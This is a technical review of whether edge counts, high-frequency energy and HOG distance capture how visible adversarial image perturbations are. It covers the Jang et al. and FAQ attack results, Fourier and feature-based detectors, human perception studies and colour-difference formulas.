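The different versions of the man's picture come from the longer 2015 paper. After finding a first reconstruction, Vondrick and colleagues searched for another with nearly the same descriptor and penalised any resemblance to the first. The versions differ subtly, and this is a single printed example. To measure how different two reconstructions could be at a given distance between descriptors, the researchers used neural network features instead of HOG. In *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, Tatu, Lauze and colleagues ask how many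 images share one HOG descriptor and whether they all show the same kind of object.

The mistakes of HOG-based detectors suggest that images with similar HOG descriptors do not always look alike. Detectors had labelled sea water as a car, buses as chairs and cherries as people, and each looked like the reported object when Vondrick and colleagues reconstructed it from its descriptor. This does not prove that the HOG distance between a bus and any particular chair is small. A detector's score is a weighted sum of the descriptor's values, so two descriptors can have the same score and still be far apart. The researchers also did not report distances between the mislabelled patches and real chairs or people.

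To test how much people could recognise in the reconstructions, online participants also sorted 2,000 reconstructed patches into 20 categories. With the dictionary method, they were right 38% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Their accuracy with this method was 68% for patches showing people but only 9% for those showing potted plants.

In the test with chairs, 25 people judged each patch. The researchers scored the answers by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the real chairs rank above the other patches. Participants scored 0.96 with the original photographs and 0.63 with the reconstructions, while the automatic detector scored 0.51.

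The gap between 0.96 and 0.63 probably overstates how much information HOG discards. A much slower method, which built a picture from random triangles over several days, recovered finer detail, so the descriptors contained information that the quick reconstructions lacked. The detector had also already scored the test patches highly, so those without chairs were unusually likely to have chair-like descriptors.

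The same kind of search could test HOG distance as a measure of visibility. A researcher could generate altered copies within a small HOG distance of a photograph, show each copy beside the original, and ask observers to pick out the copy. The share of copies they identified would indicate how often changes with a small HOG distance are visible.

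## What the three measures say about the same perturbations

Jang and colleagues applied edge counts, high-frequency energy and HOG distance to the same altered pictures. They compared four attacks: FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and their own NewtonFool. These attacks often rank differently on the three measures.

### The 2017 experiment

JSMA and DeepFool were too slow to run on every picture, so Jang and colleagues took samples. For MNIST they drew 50 pictures of each digit at random and repeated the draw ten times, for 5,000 in total. For GTSRB they drew 20 pictures of each of six signs, again ten times, for 1,200 in total. They chose signs that differed in shape, colour and amount of detail.

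The 2017 averages come from attacks on one small neural network per dataset. Both networks had three convolutional layers, which scan a picture for local patterns, and a final layer that gives each class a probability. The MNIST network classified 94.14% of test pictures correctly after six passes through the training data, and the GTSRB network classified 86.12% correctly after 100. A three-layer MNIST network that Khormali and colleagues trained for 50 passes reached 99.12%. A better-trained network might have needed larger perturbations, so the 2017 averages may not carry over to other classifiers.

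Each attack had its own tuning:

- **FGSM:** ε rose from zero in steps of 0.001 until the label changed, so each picture got roughly the smallest ε that worked.
- **JSMA:** the attack tried every wrong label as a target, and the researchers kept the result with the fewest changed pixels. It could change up to 14.5% of the pixels, always to full brightness.
- **DeepFool:** the setting that adjusts its steps stayed at the published value of 0.02.
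- **NewtonFool:** each step could be at most 1% of the picture's L2 norm.

This procedure suits FGSM well, but it may make JSMA look worse than necessary. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* explains that JSMA changes pixels to full brightness because smaller changes required more pixels. The paper also reports on a version that darkens pixels, whose changes seemed harder to see but whose success rate was only 64.7%, compared with 97.1% for brightening. Jang and colleagues used only the brightening version.

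They reported success rates only for NewtonFool, which fooled the network on all 6,200 pictures. JSMA can fail when it reaches its pixel limit, so its averages may not cover exactly the same successful attacks. No human observers judged the pictures.

### Where the rankings disagree

The results for the first traffic sign are below. The best edge count is the one closest to the original, and lower is better for the other two measures.

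| First GTSRB sign | Average edge count | High-frequency energy | HOG distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.73 | – | – |
| FGSM | 18.88 | 46.86 | 1.13 |
| JSMA | 15.04 | 54.95 | 0.42 |
| DeepFool | 14.84 | 9.67 | 0.96 |
| NewtonFool | 14.68 | 9.02 | 0.80 |

JSMA is the worst of the four attacks by high-frequency energy and the best by HOG distance. Its energy is six times NewtonFool's, and its HOG distance is about half of NewtonFool's. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each average covers 200 pictures and the gap in HOG distance is roughly ten times its standard error. Edge counts mainly separate FGSM from JSMA, DeepFool and NewtonFool, whose averages are within 0.36 edges of one another and have standard errors of about 0.5.

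The measures also disagree about the digit 1:

| MNIST digit 1 | Average edge count | High-frequency energy | HOG distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.07 | – | – |
| FGSM | 1.07 | 13.01 | 0.50 |
| JSMA | 2.39 | 50.28 | 0.85 |
| DeepFool | 1.06 | 5.14 | 0.86 |
| NewtonFool | 1.07 | 4.62 | 0.83 |

DeepFool has less than half of FGSM's high-frequency energy, but its HOG distance is 72% larger. This is probably because HOG's normalisation amplifies faint noise in nearly blank areas, so DeepFool's weaker perturbation does little to reduce the distance.

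JSMA's results are also consistent with its changing only a few pixels. An energy of 50 on an MNIST digit is about what four isolated white dots on black would produce. On a traffic sign, a few bright dots affect only a few HOG cells, and many of those cells already have strong gradients from the sign's outline and symbol. FGSM changes nearly every pixel, so it disturbs nearly every cell.

The edge detector's thresholds probably explain why FGSM does well on MNIST and badly on GTSRB. FGSM's average energy over the ten digits is 14.1, or about five grey levels per pixel if the perturbation resembles white noise. With the MNIST thresholds, a perturbation needs at least 67 levels to start an edge on a flat background. On the traffic signs, where FGSM added an average of 5.75 edges per sign, its average energy is 38.7, or about 11 levels by the same estimate for a single colour channel. Noise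 of 11 levels can produce a response of up to 98, and the high threshold is only about 53 in a dark sign with a mean brightness of 40.

The table below shows which attack did best for each digit and sign.

| Measure | Ten MNIST digits | Six GTSRB signs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge count | FGSM, DeepFool and NewtonFool all within 0.11 of the originals | NewtonFool best on five, JSMA on one |
| High-frequency energy | NewtonFool best on all ten | NewtonFool best on all six |
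| HOG distance | FGSM best on nine, NewtonFool on one | JSMA best on three, NewtonFool on two, one tie |

### What the researchers concluded

Jang and colleagues concluded that DeepFool and NewtonFool generally produced the best perturbations, typically much better than those from FGSM and JSMA. The high-frequency energy results support this for every digit and sign, but this measure partly captures the same thing as the L2 norm, which DeepFool and NewtonFool try to keep small.

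The other two measures give much weaker support. FGSM preserved the average edge count on MNIST as well as DeepFool and NewtonFool did, and it had the lowest HOG distance on nine of the ten digits. On three of the six traffic signs, JSMA's edge counts were closer to the originals than DeepFool's were. The average HOG distance over the six signs was 0.86 for both DeepFool and FGSM, 0.70 for NewtonFool and 0.67 for JSMA. The paper reports the HOG results in an appendix, and its general conclusion does not reflect them.

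Jang and colleagues also concluded that FGSM performs well on MNIST but poorly on GTSRB, and that JSMA does the opposite. The edge counts fit this pattern, and the HOG distances mostly do. High-frequency energy does not, because by that measure JSMA was the worst attack on all six signs as well as all ten digits.

Their most cautious conclusion is that NewtonFool is competitive with DeepFool and sometimes better, but the tables support a stronger claim. NewtonFool had lower high-frequency energy and a lower HOG distance than DeepFool for all sixteen digits and signs, and its edge counts were closer to the originals for all six signs. The two attacks are similar in design, so their perturbations may differ more in strength than in pattern. If so, the measures should agree. FGSM and JSMA produce very different patterns, and the measures disagree most about them.

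### Two perturbations worked by hand

Two simple perturbations of a greyscale picture 32 pixels wide and high, with brightness from 0 to 1, show how this disagreement arises.

The first perturbation is a chessboard pattern that raises and lowers alternate pixels by 8/255, or eight grey steps. The filters in the Canny detector and HOG do not respond to a one-pixel chessboard, so the edge count does not change and the HOG distance is zero. Blurring the picture first does not change either result, because it only makes the chessboard fainter.

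The chessboard perturbation falls entirely into a single Fourier coefficient, the one for the highest frequency, so its high-frequency energy is 1,024 × 8/255, or about 32. That is more than three times DeepFool's average on the first traffic sign. Yet the chessboard gets a perfect score on the other two measures, edge count and HOG distance.

There are exceptions at the picture's border and in areas that are already black or white. On pure black, pixels that should get darker stay at zero, while the others rise by eight grey steps. This is the same as brightening the area by four steps and adding a chessboard of half the strength. Gradients inside the area are still zero, but its contrast with the surroundings changes by about four steps, which could push a borderline edge across a threshold.

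The second perturbation moves a vertical edge one pixel to the left. The picture has a brightness of 0.25 to the left of the edge and 0.75 to the right, so the move brightens one column of 32 pixels by 0.5. The detector finds the same line one pixel further left, so the numbers of contours and edge pixels don't change.

However, the high-frequency energy is large. The changed column is uniform from top to bottom, so only the 32 coefficients with no vertical variation are nonzero. Each has a magnitude of 32 × 0.5 = 16. About half of them are above the cutoff, which gives a score of roughly 16 × √16 = 64.

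The HOG distance is zero for six of every eight starting positions. For the other two, some of the gradient moves into the next column of cells, and the distance can reach about 2.2, half the maximum for a picture of this size.

| Perturbation | L2 norm | Change in edge count | High-frequency energy | HOG distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard of ±8/255 | 1.0 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Edge moved by one pixel | 2.8 | 0 | about 64 | 0, or up to about 2.2 |

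How visible the chessboard is depends on how large the picture appears to the viewer. If the picture spans 14.2 degrees of the viewer's visual field, the pattern has about 1.6 cycles per degree, which people see well. At original size on an ordinary monitor, it has about 30 cycles per degree, to which people's eyes are much less sensitive. Volunteers in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* identified the altered face photograph in 60.8% of pairs when pixels could change by up to eight grey steps, and in 88.3% when the limit was sixteen. These results suggest that eight steps can be close to the limit of what people notice in a photograph, although the perturbations tested were not chessboards.

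*Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2022) gives more direct evidence about small shifts. Ghildyal and Liu cropped 50 photographs to 256 × 256 pixels and made copies with the crop shifted by up to nine pixels. Thirty people saw pairs side by side and judged whether the two pictures were the same.

| Shift in pixels | Responses that called the pair the same |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% |
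| 1 | 80.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% |
| 5 | 26.7% |
| 8 | 18.0% |

Ghildyal and Liu call a one-pixel shift imperceptible, which is a little too strong. Participants called 19.3% of the shifted pairs different, compared with 6.7% of identical pairs, so some participants probably noticed a difference. Still, most one-pixel shifts went unnoticed, even though participants knew that the pictures might differ by a shift.

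A one-pixel shift is probably easier to see in a 32-pixel picture than in the study's larger pictures if both are displayed at the same size, because each pixel of the smaller picture is then eight times as wide. The shift is roughly comparable to an eight-pixel shift in the study, which participants noticed 82% of the time. The high-frequency energy is 64 at any display size.

### What a weighted sum could repair

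A weighted sum like the one Jang and colleagues suggested could fill some of these gaps. The chessboard scores zero on two of the measures, but any sum that gives high-frequency energy a positive weight would detect it. Such a sum would also keep an attack from looking good because of one measure, as JSMA does on the first traffic sign when judged by HOG distance alone.

However, the ranking then depends on the weights. Leaving edge counts aside, JSMA beats NewtonFool on the first sign if the weight on HOG distance is more than about 121 times the weight on high-frequency energy. Otherwise NewtonFool wins. Two reasonable ways of putting the measures on a common scale give opposite results:

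- Dividing each measure by its largest possible value (1,024 for the energy and 4.24 for HOG distance) makes the HOG weight 241 times as large. JSMA then ranks first.
- Dividing each measure by its average over the four attacks (30.1 and 0.83) makes the HOG weight 36 times as large. NewtonFool then ranks first and JSMA third.

Only evidence about what people see could show which choice is more correct. Khormali and colleagues gave the three measures equal weights in their 2020 attack and cited no human data for them.

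Data from human observers could settle the weights but would not fix every error. If the moved edge stays within one column of HOG cells, both worked perturbations score zero on edges and HOG distance, so any weighted sum gives the moved edge twice the chessboard's score. If observers found the chessboard easier to see, no positive weights could rank the two correctly. Nor could any weights account for masking, because the chessboard's three scores do not depend on the picture beneath it, apart from border and clipping effects.

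LPIPS, the neural-network distance, is a practical example of this limit. It combines differences between many network features, with weights learned from human judgements. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, the best version correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed adversarial changes. Even a version based on an untrained network did better than the L2 norm, so the choice of features matters as well as the weights.

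Ghildyal and Liu then tested how well LPIPS tolerates small shifts. They used sets of three pictures, an original and two distorted copies, and checked which copy LPIPS rated closer to the original. When they moved both copies of 64-pixel pictures by one pixel, a version of LPIPS they had retrained reversed its ranking in 9.25% of cases. They reduced this to 3.48% by changing the network's design, for example by adding filters that smooth its features, without training it on shifted pictures. Its agreement with human judgements stayed almost the same. Changing the features therefore removed much of the sensitivity to shifts that remained with the learned weights. The equivalent repair for the 2017 measures would be to change how they treat a moved edge before combining the measures.

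Researchers who want to fit weights now have more data than Jang and colleagues had. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* comes with a public database of human ratings intended for designing new measures. Fazlija and colleagues collected more than 30,000 ratings and suggest using them for the same purpose. But the attacks they tested do not add faint pixel noise, so weights fitted to those ratings might not suit such noise.

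Such a study also needs pictures with perturbations that score high on some measures and low on others, such as chessboards, moved edges and scattered dots at several strengths. If every perturbation that scored high on one measure also scored high on the others, many different sets of weights would fit the ratings equally well. The researchers would also need to estimate the score at which people begin to notice a change, since even well-chosen weights only rank perturbations. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* argues for testing people on small changes, because those are what a human inspector would typically face.

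## The measures as attack objectives and as detectors

Khormali and colleagues included the three measures in an attack's objective, so that the attack lowers them while fooling the classifier. Other researchers use similar measures to detect altered images. Both uses are relevant to whether the measures can test visibility, because an attack can lower a score without making the perturbation harder to see, and a detector may respond to perturbations that nobody can see.

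### How FAQ works

Khormali and colleagues call their attack FAQ, for "False and Quality". It first ranks the pixels with JSMA's saliency map, which estimates how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's output. It then alters only the top-ranked pixels, at most 30 of the 784 in an MNIST digit and 90 of the 1,024 in a GTSRB sign. JSMA sets the pixels it chooses to full brightness, whereas FAQ looks for the best value for each one.

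It does this with particle swarm optimisation. The attack starts with 300 copies of the picture, each with random changes to the chosen pixels. In every round, the pixel values in each copy move partly towards the best values that copy has had so far and partly towards the best values among neighbouring copies. After at most 200 rounds, the attack returns the copy with the lowest value of

w₁‖x − x′‖ + w₂|E(x) − E(x′)| + w₃‖FFT(x − x′)‖ + w₄‖HOG(x) − HOG(x′)‖.

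Here x is the original, x′ is the altered copy and E is the number of edges. The terms are the pixel distance, the edge difference, the Fourier norm and the HOG distance. The paper's text describes the first term as the misclassification term, but its algorithm defines it as the pixel distance. The algorithm treats misclassification as a condition, computing the sum only for copies that the classifier gets wrong.

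### Results with and without the measures

Khormali and colleagues ran FAQ in two versions. The first minimises only the pixel distance (w₁ = 1, other weights zero), while the second gives the pixel distance a weight of 0.4 and each of the three measures 0.2. The table shows the average for the first version, then for the second. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Image set | Pixel distance | Edge difference | Fourier norm | HOG distance |
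|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.76 → 3.5 | 2.13 → 1.4 | 102.23 → 99.8 | 0.72 → 0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.89 → 2.9 | 1.49 → 1.4 | 82.5 → 82.1 | 0.66 → 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1 → 3.2 | 5.06 → 3.3 | 56.24 → 36.2 | 1.53 → 1.1 |
| GTSRB | 3.34 → 3.7 | 3.45 → 1.3 | 42.36 → 42.3 | 1.48 → 1.4 |
| Open Images | 3.76 → 3.90 | 3.24 → 1.6 | 112.36 → 107.3 | 1.86 → 1.5 |

All three measures fell on every image set, but by very different amounts. On GTSRB, the edge difference fell by 62%, the HOG distance by 5% and the Fourier norm by 0.1%, while the pixel distance rose by 11%. The second version's pixel distance was smaller than the first's only on MNIST, although Khormali and colleagues say it also achieves a smaller distance.

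The Fourier norm makes up most of the weighted sum. If the reported averages are in the units that the attack used, it contributes about 8.5 of the total of 10.8 on GTSRB before the measures are added to the attack's objective. Adding them still hardly changed the Fourier norm, probably because the Fourier norm of a perturbation is its L2 norm multiplied by a constant. The attack can reduce it only by shrinking the whole perturbation, which has to keep a certain size to change the label. The edge difference does not have this limit, since tiny changes to borderline pixels can raise or lower the edge count.

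Most of FAQ's lead over other attacks is also not due to including the measures in its objective. On GTSRB, the lowest edge difference among the five rival attacks was 9.20 (JSMA), and the lowest HOG distance was 2.04 (C&W). FAQ reached 3.45 and 1.48 when it minimised only the pixel distance. Altering a few pixels by small amounts was enough to beat the others, and adding the measures to the objective mainly reduced the edge difference further.

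### What a low score means after optimisation

A low edge difference is some evidence that a perturbation is faint if the attacker ignored edges, but much weaker evidence if the attacker searched for a low edge difference. Suppose one visible perturbation in a thousand leaves the edge count unchanged by chance. An attack that produces a single perturbation would rarely produce one of these. FAQ can try up to 300 × 200 = 60,000 copies of each picture, so if the copies were independent and their perturbations visible, about 60 would have an unchanged edge count, and FAQ's objective favours those copies.

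A search can also lower a score by making the picture worse. If a perturbation adds a speck with an outline of 8 pixels, the attack can bring the edge difference back to zero by removing the speck or by erasing 8 edge pixels from the symbol on the sign. The edge term is the same in both cases, although erasing the pixels leaves two changes for a person to notice. The pixel-distance term penalizes the extra change, but only in proportion to its weight. Economists use the name Goodhart's law for the general problem that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it.

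Khormali and colleagues capped the share of changed pixels but did not include it in the sum. On GTSRB, it rose from 7.28% to 8.0%, or from about 75 pixels to 82. They also ran a study with 70 people, but asked participants to name the object rather than look for changes.

They would reply that automated quality checks are the relevant test. This answers the objection in one case, when the check computes exactly the quantity that the attack minimised. The low score is then what the check tests for, not a proxy, so the picture passes. *Image Quality Assessment for Fake Biometric Detection* (2014) describes software that uses image quality to detect fake irises, fingerprints and faces.

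This case is narrow, though, because the check would need both the original picture and the same settings as FAQ. FAQ controls the number of edges left after a blur with a σ of 2 pixels, so a check with a lighter blur would count edges that FAQ does not control. A checker without the original could compare the suspect picture with a blurred copy of itself, but FAQ does not minimise that difference either. Khormali and colleagues conclude that FAQ would get past a detector based on these measures, but they did not run one, and they concede that a strict enough threshold would catch their pictures.

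### Detectors that use the same features

Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, built an early detector of this kind from the Fourier transform alone. They transformed each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture and kept the magnitudes of all the coefficients, 3,072 numbers per picture. They then trained logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on roughly 6,400 pairs of clean and altered pictures. The detector never saw the network under attack. On new pictures, half of them clean, its accuracy was as follows:

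| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.1% |
| BIM (repeated FGSM steps) | 93.5% |
| PGD | 93.6% |
| DeepFool | 59.0% |
| C&W | 54.7% |

The detector did little better than guessing on DeepFool and C&W, which keep their perturbations as small as they can.

Harder and colleagues also tested which frequencies are most useful for detecting attacks. For BIM, they report the AUC, the chance that a random altered picture scores higher than a random clean one. It was 53.8% for the lowest quarter of the frequencies, 98.0% and 98.5% for the two middle quarters, and 59.0% for the highest. They concluded that adversarial attacks are a middle-frequency phenomenon, which would count against the assumption that attacks mainly corrupt fine detail.

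This reading may be wrong. If Harder and colleagues divided the spectrum by coefficient number, their two middle bands held the highest frequencies, because the usual numbering of Fourier coefficients puts those in the middle. Such a mirrored spectrum would explain why the two outer bands had nearly equal scores, as did the two middle bands.

*FeatureLens* (2025) reduces each picture to 51 numbers. Most of them have a close relative among the 2017 measures:

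| 2017 measure, computed from two pictures | Counterpart in FeatureLens, computed from one |
|---|---|
| High-frequency energy | Shares of energy in low, middle and high bands, plus six other statistics of the spectrum |
| HOG distance | A 36-bin histogram of gradient directions, plus the mean, spread and entropy of the gradients |
| Edge count | Edge density |

The other two numbers describe the picture's texture and its distance from a reference set of normal pictures. Three small classifiers then learned to separate clean pictures from altered ones, using 3,000 of each per attack. The paper gives their accuracy as 97.8% to 99.75% on attacks they had trained on, although one result for PGD is higher, at 99.85%.

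On attacks the detectors had not trained on, their accuracy ranged from 86.17% to 99.6%. The lowest figure came from a detector trained on C&W and tested on DAmageNet, a published set of adversarial ImageNet pictures. Its AUC was 99.19%, so it almost always scored an altered picture above a clean one. Its errors came mainly from a cutoff that suited C&W better than DAmageNet. For comparison, a detector that examined the classifier's internal activity got 98% to 99% on known attacks but averaged 84% to 86% on unfamiliar ones.

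Half the images in these test sets are adversarial, which makes any detector look more reliable than it would be if adversarial images were rare. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, a detector that is right 99.75% of the time on both adversarial and clean images catches nearly all the adversarial ones, but it also wrongly flags about five clean images for every two adversarial ones it catches.

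The accuracy also comes from all 51 features combined. According to the paper's analysis, the frequency features and some bins of the gradient histogram contributed most. Edge density is not among the leading examples, so these results provide the least evidence about the edge count.

Corbino's detector uses only the ratio of a picture's gradient energy to its pixel energy, and needs no training on adversarial pictures. The user computes the ratio for a set of clean pictures and picks a cutoff that few of them exceed. In the peppers photograph, FGSM raised the ratio more than fourfold, while a smooth wave of equal height barely changed it. PGD multiplied the ratio by 1.9 to 2.2, depending on how the software estimates gradients. But Corbino tested only this photograph, so he has no false-alarm rate. A clean photograph of gravel could well have a higher ratio than the peppers photograph does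 after an attack.

He also expects an attacker who minimises the ratio to bring it close to its clean value, but with fewer successes or larger pixel changes. FAQ, which minimises comparable features, shows how such an attack could work. Harder and colleagues likewise left attacks on their own detector as an open question.

### Whether people could see the detected changes

These detectors are an argument against using the measures to test visibility, but only if they catch perturbations that people cannot see.

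A program can detect changes that people can't see. Suppose someone lowers every odd grey level in a photograph to the even level below it. No pixel changes by more than one grey step, but a program that looks for odd levels will find none, which practically never happens in an unaltered photograph. It is still unclear whether spectra, gradients and edges also reveal invisible changes in practice. The detector experiments could show this only if people could not see the perturbations, and none of the papers reports testing that.

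| Detector | Largest pixel change, in grey levels | Grounds for calling it invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Harder and colleagues | About 8 for FGSM, BIM and PGD | The researchers chose sizes meant "not to visually distort the images" |
| *FeatureLens* | 16 or more in one test; the main text gives no size for the others | A general statement about adversarial perturbations |
| Corbino | 16 | A general statement about adversarial perturbations |

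*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) states that the perturbations leave no obvious clues in the pixels but change the spectrum systematically. It bases this on plots of the perturbations, not observers' reports.

Studies of human observers cast doubt on the premise at 16 grey levels. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), online workers saw face pictures one at a time and judged whether each had been altered, with the answer decided by a majority of 11 workers. At a limit of 16, the majority was right for 55% to 95% of the pictures, depending on the attack. The attack with the 95% result had an average magnitude of 11.6, compared with 4.4 to 5.8 for the others. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full limit, so Corbino's FGSM picture probably resembles the pictures from the 95% attack.

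In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ten participants also compared four attacks at a limit of 16. They picked the pictures from one attack 84% of the time and those from two others about 30% of the time. They had to choose exactly half of 40 pictures, all of which were altered, so these rates rank the attacks but don't measure how many perturbations were visible.

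The premise is more plausible at eight grey levels and below. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared originals and altered copies side by side and rated the difference. The average rating stayed below 2 for limits of 1 to 8, and exceeded 2.5 at 16 and 32. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, people judged one picture at a time, at limits of up to eight. They almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed larger ones fairly often. Harder and colleagues' perturbations are therefore near the borderline, and because CIFAR-10 pictures are so small, the perturbations' visibility would depend heavily on how much the pictures were enlarged.

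Detection also gets harder as perturbations shrink. A further test of *FeatureLens* used "visual jailbreaks", images altered to make a model that reads images and text comply with harmful requests. Detection accuracy was 98.20% with no limit on the changes, 94.83% with a limit of 64 grey levels, 92.41% with 32 and 86.82% with 16. The paper gives no results for smaller limits.

We can roughly estimate how Corbino's ratio changes with the size of the perturbation. The gradient energy of noise grows with the square of the noise's size, so halving the perturbation cuts the increase in the ratio to about a quarter, as long as the noise is unrelated to the picture's edges. The first row below is Corbino's measurement with his simplest gradient estimate, and the other rows are calculated from it.

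| Largest pixel change, in grey levels | Ratio after FGSM, relative to clean | Ratio after PGD, relative to clean |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.09 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

At four grey levels, PGD would raise the ratio by about 6%. The ratio surely varies by more than that among clean photographs, so the detector would miss most perturbations that are clearly too faint to see.

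Attacks that minimise their perturbations give the same pattern. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, tested a similar Fourier detector on CIFAR-10. It caught every test picture from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at a limit of eight grey levels. It missed 53% of the pictures from DeepFool and 43% from C&W, which both minimise their perturbations, and its overall scores on both were close to guessing. The paper called the eight-level limit "unrealistically strong", meaning that a simple program would stop the attack, not that a person would see it.

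*FeatureLens* is the exception, with an accuracy of up to 99.70% on C&W. If its C&W perturbations were as faint as usual, this would be the best evidence that such features detect invisible changes. Its result may differ from those of the two Fourier detectors because it used a stronger version of C&W, or because its wider set of features captures what a spectrum misses. The detector may also have learned to recognise differences in how the clean and altered pictures were processed, such as resizing or compression. Publishing the perturbation sizes and showing the same pictures to observers would settle much of this.

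Raising a picture's resolution can make an attack easier for a program to detect but harder for a person to see, and showing this doesn't require an exact threshold. Lorenz and colleagues found that FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack became easier to detect as pictures grew from 32 to 128 pixels across. For BIM on ImageNet, the detector's F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 78.7 at 32 pixels to 84.3 at 64. If the picture is displayed at the same size, more pixels make the noise finer, and beyond about 5 cycles per degree, finer noise is harder for a person to see.

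The detector experiments give only moderate support to the argument, because their clearest successes involve perturbations that people might well have seen. The conclusion about HOG distance and the edge count does not depend on these experiments, since a change of one or two grey levels can produce a large HOG distance or add a whole outline to an edge map.

### One picture or two

A detector gets one picture and must judge whether its features are unusual, while the visibility measures compare a picture with its original. Clean pictures vary so much that a perturbation can change a measure substantially and still escape a detector that relies on the same feature.

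In the 2017 edge counts for the first traffic sign, FGSM raised the average by about five edges, but the originals' counts already had a standard deviation of 6.65. If both sets of counts follow a bell curve with that spread, a detector using the best cutoff would be right only 65% of the time for FGSM and 53% for NewtonFool, which raised the average by about one edge. Someone with the originals could see exactly how many edges each picture had gained or lost.

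If a feature is unusual enough to identify altered pictures on its own, it must also differ between many of those pictures and their originals, so a successful detector is informative about the visibility measures. A failed detector is uninformative because the feature could still differ greatly between every altered picture and its original.

The single-image test is the fair way to compare people with a detector, because the observer has no original either. Practice also matters, since Harder and colleagues' detector learned from thousands of labelled pairs, whereas the workers who judged face pictures saw one unaltered face and one heavily altered one before they started. With more training, people might learn to spot perturbations they miss at first.

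## How the measures compare with human sight

Texture hides added noise from human viewers, and a picture can change colour with almost no change in brightness. Both effects matter for adversarial perturbations, but the three measures mostly leave them out.

### Masking by texture

A pattern is harder to detect on top of another pattern with a similar spatial frequency and orientation, an effect called masking. The detection threshold rises with the contrast of the background pattern, so speckle that stands out in a clear sky can disappear in grass.

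High-frequency energy is the same wherever the noise falls, and HOG distance partly accounts for masking, but the edge count can change most where masking is strongest. Take a photograph of sky and grass with a mean brightness of 128. The rule that Jang and colleagues used for traffic signs sets the thresholds at about 86 and 170. Noise of up to eight grey steps produces a Sobel response of at most about 71 in a flat sky, so it adds no edges there. In the grass, many pixels already have responses near 170, and the same noise lifts some above that threshold and drops others below it. Nearly all of the change in the edge count therefore comes from the grass, where a person is least likely to see the noise.

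*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Bassett, Graves and Reilly, 2020) describes an attack that uses masking. Its edge-aware method runs an edge filter, such as the Sobel filter, over the original picture and gives each pixel a weight w, from 0 for a smooth area to 1 for a strong edge. Each pixel can then change by at most αw, where α is a limit for the whole picture. With α = 10, a sky pixel with a weight of 0.02 can change by up to 0.2, and a grass pixel with a weight of 0.6 by up to 6.

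An edge filter is only a rough guide to masking. It gives a high weight to both dense texture and a lone sharp outline, such as a roof against the sky. But noise along the roof's outline is easier to see than noise in grass, because the sky next to the roof is smooth.

### Colour changes at equal brightness

Bassett and colleagues also made a colour-aware version of their attack. Equal distances between red, green and blue values do not look equal to people, so the attack works in CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976. A program first converts the colour to three quantities X, Y and Z, divides each by its value for white, and then computes

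L* = 116 f(Y) − 16, a* = 500 [f(X) − f(Y)] and b* = 200 [f(Y) − f(Z)].

The function f is a cube root, except for very dark values, where it is linear. L* is lightness, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The straight-line distance between two colours in this space approximates how different they look, and the smallest difference people can notice is a distance of roughly 2.

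The commission later refined this distance. CIEDE2000, its formula from 2000, splits the difference into lightness (ΔL′), colourfulness (ΔC′) and hue (ΔH′):

ΔE = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H)]

The divisors S_C and S_H are larger for strong colours, where people are less sensitive to a given difference. R_T corrects an error in the blues. Bassett and colleagues kept the simpler CIELAB distance because CIEDE2000 is not a straight-line distance in any colour space, which makes it harder to use in a fast attack.

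The table applies both formulas to three changes. The first two come from an illustration by Bassett and colleagues, who drew shapes on a pure blue background. The third is the shift from green towards red that leaves a greyscale edge map unchanged, here applied to a mid-grey patch.

| Change, in levels out of 255 | Change in grey level | CIELAB distance | CIEDE2000 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure blue, red rises by 51 | +15 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
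| Pure blue, green rises by 51 | +30 | 17.2 | 5.4 |
| Mid-grey, red rises by 60 and green falls by 31 | −0.3 | 40 | 24 |

The first two changes are the same size in red, green and blue values, but the second looks much larger. The edge count ranks the first and third changes in the wrong order. A reddish patch on a pure blue picture has a Sobel response of about 61 at its border. The traffic-sign rule sets the high threshold for a picture this dark at about 39, so the detector marks an outline around a patch that people can barely see. The border of the red patch on grey has a response of about 1, so the detector marks nothing.

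Computing high-frequency energy and HOG distance from the separate colour channels can avoid this error. Both measures would still weight 51 levels of red and 51 levels of green equally.

Colour distances such as CIELAB describe how different fairly large, even patches look. People see fine patterns in colour much less well than fine patterns in brightness, so adding up CIELAB distances pixel by pixel overstates how visible a fine coloured speckle is.

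### Recognition in the FAQ study

Khormali and colleagues provide the only human evidence that accompanies any of the three measures. They showed 70 participants pictures altered by FAQ, their attack that minimises the measures, using ten pictures from each of four image sets. Participants said whether they could interpret each picture and, if so, chose a label from a list.

| Image set | Could interpret the picture | Chose the correct label |
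|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| MNIST | 96.0% | 92.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9% | 88.8% |
| GTSRB | 85.1% | 73.6% |

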